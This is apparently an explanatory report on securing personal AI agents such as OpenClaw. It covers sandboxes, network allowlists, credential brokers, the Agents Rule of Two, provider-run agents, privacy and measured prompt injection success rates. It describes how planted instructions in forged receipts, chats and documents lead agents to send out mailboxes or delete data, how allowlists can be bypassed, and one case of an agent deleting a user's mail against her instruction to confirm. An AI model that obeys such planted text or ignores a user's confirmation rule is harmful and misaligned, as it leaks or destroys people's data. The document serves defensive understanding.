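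Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester who has demonstrated an attack through ClawHub, expects most people to decide that broad access is worth the risk. "The robot butlers are useful, they're not going away", he wrote, and he thinks the economics make wide adoption inevitable whatever the security risks. His prediction doesn't show that these users are wise. But if he is right, telling ordinary users that broad access is too dangerous will protect few of them, and Microsoft's list of precautions for those who go ahead anyway may do more good than its advice not to.

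## The case for confining the agent, at home or on a provider's servers

If people are going to run personal agents whatever the risk, someone has to limit the damage when a model obeys text it shouldn't. Some engineers assume this will happen sooner or later, so they treat the model as untrustworthy and put the limits in ordinary software that it can't change. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) argues that agents of this type are insecure by default because they combine untrusted input, autonomous action, extensions and privileged access in a single loop. The paper treats this as a software engineering problem, not a fault peculiar to one product.

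What happened to Summer Yue's inbox shows why an agent's limits need to be enforced by software. Her instruction to confirm before acting was only text in a prompt. If the agent had logged in with a credential that could read mail but not delete it, the mail server would have refused the deletions, no matter how the model interpreted her instruction.

Engineers who agree on this much still disagree about who should set the limits. Some want users to do it at home, some want employers to impose limits on staff, and some would leave it to the company that supplies the model. The mechanisms are much the same in each case.

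### What each layer stops

The usual first step is to give the agent a container or a virtual machine. A container is a group of programs that the operating system limits to certain files and network connections. A virtual machine runs its own operating system, so it uses more memory but shares less with the host computer. When the model requests a shell command, the harness runs it inside the container or virtual machine. Unless a flaw lets the command escape, it can reach only what the user has put there.

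OpenClaw describes its own sandbox in *The trust boundary*. With Docker or Podman, two common container programs, the default container has no network connection, a read-only system disk and no administrator rights. While the sandbox is active, the gateway rejects any request to run a command on the host. If the user has asked for a sandbox but not set one up, commands fail. The user can share folders with the container, and the gateway checks each path twice because a link inside a permitted folder may lead to a forbidden one.

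These settings would stop the iPad task at the mail search, because gog has to contact Google and the container has no network access. So anyone who turns on the sandbox soon has to decide what outside access to restore.

The normal way to do this is with an allowlist of network destinations. The agent's traffic goes through a proxy, a program that blocks any destination that isn't on the list. For the mail search, the list might contain only Google's mail service. If a forged receipt told the agent to upload the mailbox to a stranger's server, the proxy would block the connection. OpenAI (2026) uses a version of this internally for Codex, its coding agent. Its proxy allows expected sites, blocks some by name (such as pastebin.com, where anyone can post text) and requires approval when Codex tries an unfamiliar one.

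An allowlist only works on traffic that has to pass through the proxy. The OpenClaw project acknowledges that its allowlist for commands on the host covers "cooperating traffic only", so a program that opens a raw connection can bypass it unless the user adds a firewall. An agent can also send data out through permitted sites. The receipt task requires Gmail to be on the list, and an agent that can send email through Gmail can email data to an attacker.

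A credential broker protects against a different loss, the theft of the agent's keys. In a simple setup, the agent's programs can read an API key from a file, so an attacker who plants an instruction can ask the agent for it. A broker keeps the key outside the sandbox and gives the agent a placeholder to use in its requests. The broker swaps in the real key after a request leaves the sandbox. In NVIDIA's design for its NemoClaw software, a proxy does this by rewriting the authorization header, the line of a web request that carries the sender's credentials.

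OpenClaw can also issue short-lived credentials. If the user sends a coding job to a temporary cloud machine, the gateway gives that machine a credential that expires after ten minutes. The gateway also relays the machine's requests to the model, so the machine never holds the model provider's key. A thief who copied the credential could use it for at most ten minutes, whereas an ordinary API key works until somebody notices the theft and cancels the key.

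But a broker attaches the key to bad requests as well as good ones. If a planted instruction makes the model ask Google to delete the mailbox, the request goes out with valid authorization. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions the agent has permission to take there. Narrower credentials help, and so do narrower tools. Akamai's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* recommends replacing the general shell with specific commands approved in advance. For the receipt, "search mail" and "text my brother" would be enough. The agent would, however, lose the ability to improvise that delighted Steinberger when his prototype worked out how to handle a voice message.

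The agent can also have its own accounts. 1Password, which makes a password manager, describes a customer who installed OpenClaw on their main laptop, "got spooked by how much it could touch", and moved it to a separate Mac mini with its own email address and 1Password account, as if it were a new employee. The user can then share individual passwords with the agent and close its accounts without changing their own. In the receipt task, the user could forward mail from shops to the agent's address, so the agent would not need access to the main mailbox. The brother would also see that the reply came from the agent, which he could not tell in the original setup. The agent would not have old receipts unless the user forwarded them too.

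Finally, the logs should be somewhere the agent can't edit them. In OpenClaw's standard setup, the transcript is in a database on the same computer where the agent has an unrestricted shell, so a hijacked agent could probably alter the record of what it did. With the temporary cloud machines, the lasting transcript exists only on the gateway. Users can work out what to undo from the logs, although logs don't prevent any damage. A useful log also contains the prompts and the results of the tools, so it is another private file to protect.

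### The Agents Rule of Two

Each layer costs some convenience, so people need a way to decide which ones a task requires. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
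- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three in one session, the agent should not run autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the designers need some other reliable check.

The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but its property C includes changing or deleting things as well as sending data out. The rule therefore covers destructive attacks, which his test leaves out.

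The iPad task has all three properties. Meta discusses a similar case, an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, and the options it gives there apply fairly directly to the iPad task.

- **Remove A.** The harness shows the model only email from senders the user trusts, so the forged receipt never reaches it. The user has to know which shop sold the iPad, and the harness has to confirm that the email really came from there, since a sender's name is easy to fake. The brother's message has to count as trusted too, including anything he has forwarded.
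- **Remove B.** The agent has no access to private data. It then can't find the receipt, and if the user finds it and pastes it in, most of the work is done.
- **Restrict C.** The agent reads everything but can write only to trusted recipients, or only after the user has checked the draft.

Restricting C fits this task best, and it doesn't have to involve an approval prompt. The harness could permit only one outward action, a text to the brother. A forged receipt could still make the agent tell him the wrong iPad model or something embarrassing from the mailbox, but the stranger who wrote the receipt would receive nothing.

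The user would have to close several other routes for this to hold. An unrestricted shell restores property C, and so does a mail credential that can delete or send. Web access can too, because an agent can put private data into the address of a page it requests, where whoever runs the site can read it. The travel assistant in Meta's example may therefore visit only addresses from trusted sources, never ones it has put together itself.

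Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. For example, it could search the web without access to anything private, then lose the ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. The agent can't be allowed to switch back, because its context still contains text written by strangers. This doesn't help in the receipt example, where the last step is to send a message.

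A new session resets the count, since the model starts with an empty context. Persistent memory weakens this reset, because anything an attacker has planted in MEMORY.md is loaded again along with the user's own notes. OpenClaw excludes untrusted sources when its background process promotes notes, but not when the agent writes to memory directly. A user who relies on new sessions to satisfy the rule should probably also stop the agent from writing to memory in any session where it reads strangers' text.

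The rule has other limits, most of which Meta acknowledges. A user may approve a bad action without reading it. The agent can make serious mistakes with no attacker involved, as Yue's apparently did. An agent without private access that reads hostile text and can contact anyone may still send spam to other people, so Meta's claim that removing this access leaves an injection with "no meaningful impact" is true only for the user. Meta also expects trouble with background processes, where asking a person to approve each step is disruptive or doesn't work. This is a large exception, because much of what people want from a personal agent is background work.

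### Where users can draw the boundary

NanoClaw relies on containers for protection, and Hermes Agent's security policy gives a reason for doing so: "The only security boundary against an adversarial LLM is the operating system." On this view, the user should count only on limits that the operating system enforces, whatever else the harness does to restrain the model.

OpenClaw's developers object that a virtual machine around the whole application protects the host but doesn't separate the parts inside it, which may include the agent loop, the chat connections, the credentials and the shell. This matters for a personal agent because many users have more to lose from a compromised mailbox than from a compromised Mac, and the token that opens the mailbox may be in the virtual machine with the agent.

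Their preferred design keeps the gateway outside the sandbox as a trusted component and runs only commands inside it. The gateway holds the credentials and checks each request against its policy, which makes it a bigger target. OpenClaw acknowledges that "native" plugins, which load into the gateway's own process, have no sandbox, so installing a bad one undoes much of the separation.

NVIDIA's NemoClaw instead runs all of OpenClaw inside a sandbox. A separate program outside the sandbox, called OpenShell, enforces the network rules and passes requests to the model. According to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Enterprise Readiness and Admin Capability Guidance*, if the agent tries to reach a site that isn't on the list of allowed sites, OpenShell blocks the request and shows it in a terminal window, where the operator can approve it. The approval lasts until the operator destroys that sandbox and creates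 a new one. The credentials for the model always stay outside the sandbox.

If the receipt task had run under NemoClaw, the operator would have had to permit Google's mail service before the search could work. An upload to an unknown server would have appeared in the terminal as a blocked request. This is a real improvement on the standard setup, but it depends on someone who can tell a legitimate address from a hostile one. If a scheduled job needs a new site at three in the morning, there is probably nobody at the terminal to approve it, and the job would have to wait.

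NVIDIA acknowledges other gaps in NemoClaw, which it calls a reference stack in active development, for one trusted operator on one machine. The network rules don't apply if someone starts the agent outside the managed route. On Linux kernels older than version 5.13, some of the file restrictions fall back to weaker ones. NemoClaw doesn't cap spending, so a runaway agent can use up the user's money unless they set a limit with the model's provider. NVIDIA also leaves the operator to approve sites, choose the provider, replace old credentials and decide when to loosen the policy. A company can assign someone to do this, but in a household it falls to whoever installed the agent.

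Engineers haven't settled where the boundary should go. NVIDIA's *Reference Architecture*, a design for businesses, puts the agent and its tools together in one virtual machine. OpenClaw's developers favor putting only the tools in the sandbox and running the agent in a separate control plane, an arrangement that *Reference Architecture* mentions as a possible future version. For a home user, where the credentials are kept probably matters more than whether the sandbox is a container or a virtual machine.

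### How OpenAI confines agents for its own staff

OpenAI runs OpenClaw agents internally and has far more resources for confining them than any household. It says its approach to persistent agents combines trusted control-plane services (software that manages the agents from outside), the Codex sandbox, automatic review, agent identity and observability (keeping records from which people can reconstruct what an agent did).

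The company's May 2026 account of Codex describes how several of these parts apply to coding agents. The sandbox limits where Codex can write and whether it can reach the network. Codex needs approval to go beyond those limits, which may come from a second model that reviews the planned action. Some harmless commands, such as viewing a proposed code change, can run outside the sandbox without approval. Codex searches OpenAI's stored copies of web pages instead of contacting the live sites. The logs record prompts, approval decisions, tool results, and the connections that the proxy allowed or refused. When a security alert mentions Codex, another AI agent reads the logs first and passes its analysis to the security team.

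OpenAI's administrators can also set requirements that employees cannot override. OpenClaw has strict settings too, and its "openclaw security audit" command warns when an installation no longer follows them. But at home, the person who receives the warning is usually the person who loosened the settings, and a user who is tired of blocked requests can switch the sandbox off in a minute. This is a serious argument for letting someone else set the limits, though people who run their own agent to set their own rules will dislike giving up that control.

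OpenAI's agents still seem useful despite the limits. Lin (2026), in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, reports that they have full access to codebases and plugins, and quotes an OpenAI engineer, RJ Marsan, on an agent called Androidclaw. Marsan says it can respond to a complaint about glitchy streaming by tracing the fault, writing a fix, publishing it with video evidence and merging it into the code. This is one enthusiastic employee's account, in a launch announcement that gives no figures for attacks or mistakes. Androidclaw also works mainly with colleagues' messages and the company's own code, so it probably reads hostile text less often than an agent with a public email address does. Still, OpenAI's experience suggests that a confined agent can do valuable work if its owner has the staff to build and monitor the confinement.

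Other organizations may get some of this ready-made from OpenClaw Enterprise, which Lin announced on September 29, 2026. It began at OpenAI, which donated it to the OpenClaw Foundation. It combines hard boundaries between trusted and untrusted workloads with sandboxing, review by language models and detailed permissions. It is free, and organizations run it on their own infrastructure. When he announced it, Lin considered it ready only for internal pilots, with version 1.0 due later that year. He says most IT departments' default response has been to ban agents like OpenClaw.

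A month earlier, OpenClaw's documentation had said the ordinary product suited both a single laptop and a hardened team deployment, "with configuration as the only difference". The new platform suggests that many organizations wanted protections beyond configuration. Some had already built their own. United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization* describes an OpenClaw deployment that gives each user's workspace its own isolated browser, so a malicious page opens there instead of on the user's computer.

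### Letting a provider run the agent

Most people don't have an IT department, and a provider-run agent gives them something like one. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that each get their own cloud computer, as slabb reported in *Always-on agents arrived this week. Here's the gate for what they read*. The user doesn't have to keep a Mac mini running or learn about containers.

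The clearest gain is separation from the home machine. A dot's commands run on a computer that doesn't hold the user's files or saved browser passwords, so a planted instruction to wipe the disk would affect only a replaceable machine. A careful OpenClaw user can get the same protection from a spare computer, but has to buy it and set it up.

The provider also installs security fixes. OpenClaw's public list contained 647 security advisories on August 27, 2026, and a fix protects only the people who install it. A company that runs the harness on its own servers can update every customer's agent at once. This may be the most valuable thing a provider offers someone who would otherwise install OpenClaw and forget about it.

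Neither gain protects the agent from malicious text in the material it reads. A dot would need access to the mailbox to find the iPad receipt, so the stranger's forged receipt would reach its model too. Slabb points out that such an agent spends the night reading inboxes and other material that nobody has just reviewed. The Rule of Two applies equally wherever the computer is. A provider can enforce it more consistently than most users would, but only by limiting what the agent does or interrupting its owner.

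Customers can also share the work with a provider. *Introducing the Agents API* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a service for developers in which OpenAI runs the harness and sends tool requests to a sandbox, which the customer can host. OpenAI plans something similar for businesses through its acquisition of Ona. The agents would work inside the customer's own cloud, while OpenAI supplies the model and the orchestration. An OpenClaw plugin divides the work differently, using Codex's agent loop while the user's gateway keeps the channels, policy and stored sessions. Codex itself can also run on a customer's computer, where it enforces user-controlled limits on file and network access, according to *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026).

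| Arrangement | Where the harness runs | Where commands run | Who sets the limits | Who installs fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, standard settings | The user's computer | The same computer, with no sandbox | The user | The user |
| OpenClaw, sandbox on | The user's computer | A container or another machine | The user | The user |
| NemoClaw | A sandbox on a machine the user manages | The same sandbox | The user, through rules that OpenShell enforces | The user |
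| Agents API, customer's own sandbox | OpenAI's servers | The customer's machines | OpenAI and the customer | OpenAI for the harness, the customer for the sandbox |
| Dots | OpenAI's servers | A cloud computer from OpenAI | Mainly OpenAI | OpenAI |

Users of a fully provider-run agent give up most of the control over storage, model, permissions and code that draws people to OpenClaw. They also can't inspect the boundary that protects them, so they have to trust the provider's description of it.

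The limits a provider sets may also serve its own interests. OpenClaw's developers make a similar argument against Hermes Agent, whose maker sells subscriptions for $20 to $200 a month and has investors who expect a return. They tell readers to "pick the incentive you want pointed at you", and note that their own foundation sells nothing. A company that sells both the model and the agent has even more reason to keep customers from leaving. But OpenClaw's foundation depends on donations, and its donors and partners include OpenAI, Microsoft and NVIDIA, so it isn't free of commercial interests either.

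Running agents on a provider's servers also concentrates risk. A provider with millions of users can access all their mailboxes, and a single break-in or faulty update could affect everyone. Home installations spread that risk only partly, because thousands of them may run the same unpatched version and an attacker can search for them automatically.

Whether it is worth giving up control for the security of a provider's agent depends on how the user would otherwise run their own. Someone who would run OpenClaw on their main laptop with the default settings is probably safer with a provider's agent, at least if they connect the same accounts to it. Someone who would run the agent in a sandbox, keep the credentials outside it, allow only read access to mail and install updates promptly gains much less security by switching, and loses control they would have used.

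## Does running locally keep data private and the user in charge?

Moving to a provider's agent reduces a home user's privacy only if running the agent at home had kept their data private. For most OpenClaw users, running it at home keeps their data only partly private. Their own computer stores the data, but a company's computer reads whatever the agent is working on. *OpenJarvis* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) observes that OpenClaw and Hermes Agent send nearly every query to cloud models, often with sensitive local data in it. Calling an agent "local" usually means that its harness runs on the user's device, whether or not the model does.

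### What stays on the machine and what leaves it

According to *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), OpenClaw stores its configuration, session state, dialogue records and logs on the user's machine. But copies of most of this data can leave the machine while the agent works.

| Data | Where OpenClaw keeps it | When a copy leaves, if the model is remote |
|---|---|---|
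| Documents and email | The disk or the mail service | When the agent opens them |
| USER.md and MEMORY.md | Plain text files | At the start of a session |
| Transcripts | A SQLite database | With each further turn of the same conversation |
| Search index of the notes | The disk | When OpenAI's service computes the embeddings, which is the default |
| Keys and tokens | The disk | When the gateway uses them, or if the agent reads the file that holds them |
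| Chat messages | The transcript and the chat app | Whenever the user and the agent talk |
| Web searches and page requests | The transcript | Whenever the agent goes online |

A local model keeps the data in the first three rows on the user's own devices, as long as no tool sends it out. It doesn't change the last two rows. Telegram, for example, can read what people write to a bot because its end-to-end encryption doesn't cover bots, whereas Signal can't read the messages it carries. The search index is easy to overlook, and someone who installs a local model but leaves the memory search on its default setting may still be sending notes to OpenAI.

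OpenClaw 2.0 has an incognito mode, which is off by default. According to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, this mode keeps the conversation out of the normal transcript and the automatic memory. But the model's provider still receives every message, and tools can still write files and contact outside services.

Privacy depends on what the agent can access as well as what it sends. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, give the example of a user who asks for a reply to one email. An agent with broad access can also draw on the rest of the mailbox, contacts, calendar and local files that might help with the draft. They recommend limiting the agent at first to the message, its thread and the reply, and having it ask the user before going further.

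Some leaks involve no company or attacker. In another of their examples, a student in a lab tells a shared agent about a medical appointment on Friday afternoon, and the agent could reveal it when another student later asks who is free on Friday. A family that shares one agent could easily have the same problem, wherever the model runs.

### A month of inbox monitoring

OpenClaw suggests a simple first job for an agent: watch the inbox for emails from the children's school and send a Telegram message when something important arrives. How much of the mailbox a remote model sees depends on how the user sets this up. The estimate below rests on invented but plausible figures:

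- The user receives 60 emails a day, or 1,800 in a 30-day month.
- An average email is 500 tokens long, so the month's mail comes to 900,000 tokens.
- The school sends three of the 60.
- The sender, subject and first line together take 50 tokens.

| Setup | Emails the model reads in full | Mail text that reaches the provider | Share of the month's mail text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens every new email | 1,800 | 900,000 tokens | 100% |
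| The agent looks at the sender, subject and first line, then opens one email in five | 360 | 252,000 tokens | 28% |
| A rule in the mail service passes on only the school's emails | 90 | 45,000 tokens | 5% |

The middle setup is less private than 28% suggests, because the provider still learns who wrote to the user, when, and on roughly what subject. Jin and colleagues point out that such metadata can reveal working routines, relationships and periods of absence. The mail rule is much better because it takes a few minutes to set up, needs no special hardware, and cuts the exposure by 95% even with a remote model. But it misses a message from a teacher's private address, which the agent would probably have caught. In every setup, Telegram also receives the alerts.

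These figures count each email once, but the harness sends the same text repeatedly. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected OpenClaw logs from one organization's staff, in which 110,170 sessions took 450,766 model calls, or about four per session. If the harness fetches the mail after the first call, it sends the text with each of the next three, so 900,000 tokens become 2.7 million.

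The heartbeat can multiply this further. A check every 30 minutes makes 1,440 runs a month. If each run sends the full history, at about 100,000 tokens, the total is 144 million tokens. Nearly all of this is repeated text, which raises the bill but gives the provider little new information. But the history also includes conversations unrelated to school, so it is better to run this job in a fresh session.

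### What the provider may do with the text

Whether a provider may train its models on a user's text often depends more on the type of account than on the company. Under their terms at the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic did not train on text that customers sent through the paid API unless the customer agreed. Google made the same promise for its paid Gemini API but not for the free version. All three could train on the chats of consumers who had not opted out. Providers revise these terms often, so it is worth reading the current ones before connecting a mailbox.

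A company that promises not to train on text may still keep it. According to Anthropic's documentation from May 2026, the company offers "zero data retention" to organizations, each of which has to enable it separately. The arrangement is for businesses such as healthcare companies, so a family with a personal subscription is unlikely to have it.

OpenClaw's simpler setup makes these distinctions easier to miss, because the installer starts from whatever AI access the computer already has. A user who accepts an existing consumer sign-in may also be accepting consumer data terms for their whole inbox.

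### Running the model at home as well

With a local model, no model provider sees the text. The main obstacle to running one is memory. The size of a model's weights in bytes is roughly the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with 27 billion parameters at 6 bits each therefore needs about 20 GB, plus room for the text it is working on.

In *AgBench*, Han and Saikumar (2026) ran a model of this size, Qwen3.8-27B, on two machines that a keen individual could own. One was a PC with an NVIDIA RTX 5090, a graphics card with 32 GB of memory. The other was a compact computer with an AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 processor and 128 GB of shared memory, 96 GB of it assigned to the graphics processor. They limited the local model to 65,536 tokens of text at a time, against a million for the hosted one, so a heartbeat run with 100,000 tokens of history would not fit in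 the local model.

"Runs locally" can mean anything from a Mac mini to a small server. Saad-Falcon and colleagues give a sample configuration for a Mac mini with 24 GB of memory, using a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and a simple agent. Their best local model, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 80.3% over eight benchmarks, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 83.5%. But at 8 bits per parameter its weights take about 122 GB, too much for the single 80 GB data-center card in their sample workstation. Compressed to 4 bits, the weights would take about 61 GB and fit on the AMD machine, though the reported scores don't show how well the model would then work. *ClawArena* (2026), another benchmark, used four 48 GB cards to host its two open models.

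#### How well local models do the work

Models that fit on a good home machine do noticeably worse than the best hosted ones. The first row below compares models on 281 tasks that Lv and colleagues reconstructed from real OpenClaw sessions. The other rows come from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B inside OpenClaw. PinchBench covers everyday agent work such as handling email and calendars, and GAIA consists of questions that need research and multi-step reasoning.

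| Test | Hosted model | Smaller open model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealClawBench | Claude Opus 4.7: 65.8% | Gemma 4 31B: 45.7% | 20.1 |
| PinchBench, standard OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.6: 96.0% | Qwen3.5-9B: 62.3% | 33.7 |
| PinchBench, retuned harness | Claude Opus 4.6: 96.0% | Qwen3.5-9B: 88.4% | 7.6 |
| GAIA, standard OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.6: 58.0% | Qwen3.5-9B: 19.2% | 38.8 |
| GAIA, retuned harness | Claude Opus 4.6: 58.0% | Qwen3.5-9B: 41.5% | 16.5 |

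For the retuned rows, Saad-Falcon and colleagues kept the small model but used their own harness, with prompts, tool descriptions, memory and runtime settings adapted to the model. This recovered more than half of the loss, which suggests that much of the problem lies in harnesses written for large hosted models. *Mingbird* (2026), which presents a harness for small models on an ordinary Windows computer, makes the same criticism of three other harnesses. The choice of harness can also affect larger models. In *WildClawBench* (2026), MiMo V2 Pro's score differed by 18 points between Claude Code and Hermes Agent.

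However, an ordinary user who selects a local model in OpenClaw gets the results in the standard rows. PinchBench also has only 23 tasks. Saad-Falcon and colleagues can improve the small model further through an automated search, but by default a hosted model guides the search by reading records of the agent's work. Their software first removes personal details from those records, and users who want all data to stay on their device can use a larger local model instead.

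The size of the gap also depends on the task. On RealClawBench tasks that involve creating files, Gemma 4 31B scored 25.1% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 66.1%. On tasks that involve looking things up in data or code, they scored 56.1% and 68.6%. Sorting school emails is probably closer to the second kind, and inbox monitoring is also where a local model protects the most private text.

Han and Saikumar's local model completed 35 of 60 tasks on the RTX 5090 when it worked on one at a time, but 12 when it worked on eight at once. The hosted model's results varied much less. A household will rarely have eight jobs running together, so the first figure is more relevant. But the hosted model was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which came eighth of fourteen on RealClawBench, so the local model would probably have compared less well with the best hosted models.

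Han and Saikumar found that local agents generally took longer to finish, while Saad-Falcon and colleagues found them about four times faster. Saad-Falcon's group used hardware ranging up to data-center cards, which may explain much of the difference. Home users will probably see speeds closer to those Han and Saikumar found.

Han and Saikumar also tested two ways of combining local and hosted models. Either the hosted model leads and delegates actions to the local one, or the local model leads and consults the hosted one when needed. Combining them can improve the success rate, but it doesn't always cost less than using the hosted model alone, and how much data is exposed depends on what the local model passes on. Han and Saikumar favor having the local model lead and request specific help, which is close to Steinberger's compromise of sending a stronger model only limited information.

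#### Whether smaller models are easier to fool

Steinberger's warning that weak local models are gullible has some support. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), planted instructions succeeded 84% to 90% of the time against three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5. But size alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) tested seven open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, using notices to pilots as the hostile text. Attacks succeeded 53% to 64% of the time, with no clear trend by size. The rate was 63.9% for the smallest model, 63.2% for one with 70 billion parameters and 56.7% for the largest.

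Hosted models aren't reliably safer either. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) recorded successful attacks in 26.3% of runs with GPT-5 and 10.4% with Qwen3-4B, one of the smallest models they tested. In tests of OpenClaw itself, *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) reports attack success rates of 37% for GPT-5.2 and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, an open model. The best hosted models probably resist attacks better than any model that runs at home, but buying more memory to run a larger open model may not improve resistance.

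A local model therefore keeps the mailbox private from the model's provider but not from an attacker, because a model that follows a planted instruction can still send the mail out through a chat service or the web. Local models also score between 10 and 40 points lower on most of these tests.

### Keys and transcripts on the disk

Data stored on the user's device needs protection too. According to Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem*, OpenClaw kept every API key in one plaintext file that every skill could read, and a campaign of malicious skills targeted that file. Version 2.0 added a local store for secrets. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an article in The Register, this store doesn't encrypt the secrets on the disk. Help Net Security reports that the new browser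 app also keeps an unencrypted snapshot of part of the transcript in the browser's profile, which is a risk on a shared computer.

The lack of encryption is less serious than it sounds for some threats, and encryption would do little against others. According to Jin and colleagues, OpenClaw's own guidance is to encrypt the whole disk of the computer that runs the gateway. The table compares this with encrypting only the secret store.

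| Who is trying to get the data | Full-disk encryption | An encrypted secret store |
|---|---|---|
| A thief who takes the computer while it is off | Stops them | Protects the keys but not the transcripts |
| Someone who obtains a backup or synced copy of the folder | Doesn't help, unless the backup is encrypted too | Protects the keys, if the decryption key is elsewhere |
| A malicious skill on the running computer | Doesn't help | Stops a simple copy of the file, but not a skill that asks for the keys as the gateway does |
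| A hijacked agent | Doesn't help | Doesn't help much |
| The model's provider | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |

But the gateway must be able to decrypt the keys by itself, because nobody is there to type a password when a scheduled job runs at night. Other programs that run with the same permissions can often decrypt them too. A hijacked agent may not even need to read a key, because it can use gog, the mail program from the iPad task, to search the mailbox with the Google authorization gog already has. A Mac mini that stays on all day also has its disk unlocked all day.

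Auth0 concludes that the answer is delegation, in which the user grants a program limited authority, and not encryption. Auth0 sells login and authorization services, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the argument is sound. If a thief steals a credential that can only read mail, the damage is limited. Encryption would still be worth adding, because computers get stolen and people leave backups in careless places. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes hundreds of exposed control panels that leaked their configuration files over the internet, and encryption would not have helped their owners.

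Keeping less data also helps against every attacker in the table. Jin and colleagues describe a user who asks for help with a doctor's visit, a dinner and the tone of some messages. Each request reveals little, but together they build a record of the user's health, habits and friends. The researchers suggest deleting transcripts once nobody needs them for review, storing short approved summaries in long-term memory, and never putting a password or one-time code there. Help Net Security sensibly advises users to make a backup before upgrading, but that backup is another copy to protect.

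### Who can cut the agent off

Of the four kinds of control described earlier, control over the model depends most on other companies. The clearest case in 2026 is Anthropic's treatment of people who want to use a Claude subscription, which has a fixed monthly price, in someone else's harness. Steinberger's friend in Austria lost his access this way. The rules then changed several times:

- **May.** Anthropic did not permit outside developers to offer Claude login in their own applications, or to route requests through their users' Free, Pro or Max plans. They had to use API keys, which Anthropic bills by the token. It also announced that from June 15, subscribers' use of its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, would draw on a separate monthly credit.
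- **June 15.** Anthropic paused the change on the day it was due to start. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), use of the toolkit and of third-party apps would still count against the ordinary subscription limits "for now".
- **July 6.** A programmer reported something different in Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026). When he signed in to the Pi harness with his Claude account, Pi warned that Anthropic would bill third-party use by the token, outside the plan, and he says it did.
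- **October 7.** Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans. Subscribers who sign in to the toolkit with their plan still draw on its ordinary limits.

The programmer's account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. Anthropic's page is the better source on its policy, though his post better shows what one customer paid. Either way, a Claude subscriber who connects OpenClaw through an existing sign-in is relying on a pause that Anthropic can end.

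After losing a subscription, a user's costs depend on how much the agent does. Lv and colleagues spent $46.54 to run Claude Opus 4.7 through their 281 tasks, or about 17 cents per task. At that rate, 20 tasks a day would cost about $100 a month, half of what Steinberger's friend had been paying. A user whose agent sends 144 million tokens a month through its heartbeat would pay much more.

OpenAI has been more welcoming. It supports the project, and OpenClaw accepts ChatGPT and Codex sign-ins. But dots compete with OpenClaw, so OpenAI too may come to prefer that customers use its own product.

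A provider can also retire a model for everyone. Nguyen and colleagues have no normal-use scores for Claude 3 Haiku because it was retired before they could run those tests. A user whose agent depends on how a particular model behaves can lose that model in the same way.

OpenClaw users can switch away from any single model supplier. On RealClawBench, MiMo V2.5 Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, solved 60.1% of the tasks for $11.87. A user who lost access to Claude Opus 4.7 could switch to MiMo, keep the same notes, channels and skills, and pay about a quarter as much for a score less than six points lower. This ability to switch is the best evidence that a local harness gives its user more control than a closed assistant does. But switching reduces privacy, because the new provider also receives USER.md and MEMORY.md at the start of a session, and the old one may still have its copies.

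A user who wants a fallback that no supplier can withdraw needs a local model already saved on their device. It would do some jobs badly, but it could keep checking for the school's emails while the user looked for another provider.

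## Can the agent be kept from obeying text it reads?

Switching to another model affects an agent's security as well as its price and privacy, because some models obey strangers' text far more readily than others. No current model is guaranteed to treat an email purely as data rather than as instructions. Researchers can measure how often an agent obeys such instructions and how much each defence lowers that rate. The published rates range from zero to 100%, partly because the models differ and partly because the tests measure very different things.

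### Tests on OpenClaw itself

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran one of the more realistic tests. They installed OpenClaw on a rented server with working Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram test accounts, a browser and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They left hostile instructions where the agent would come across them. Each of the 169 cases combines a place to plant the instructions, a style of wording and a harmful goal, such as emailing a summary of the inbox to an outsider or switching off the firewall. An attack counts as successful only if the planted text influenced the agent and the agent achieved the harmful goal.

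| Where the instruction was | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats (15 cases) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local documents (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Links to code (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web tutorials (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

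The totals depend heavily on the mix of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 18 cases, and 15 of them were group chats. Without the group chats, its failure rate would be 1.9%, and the rates for all five models would range from 1.9% to 22.7%.

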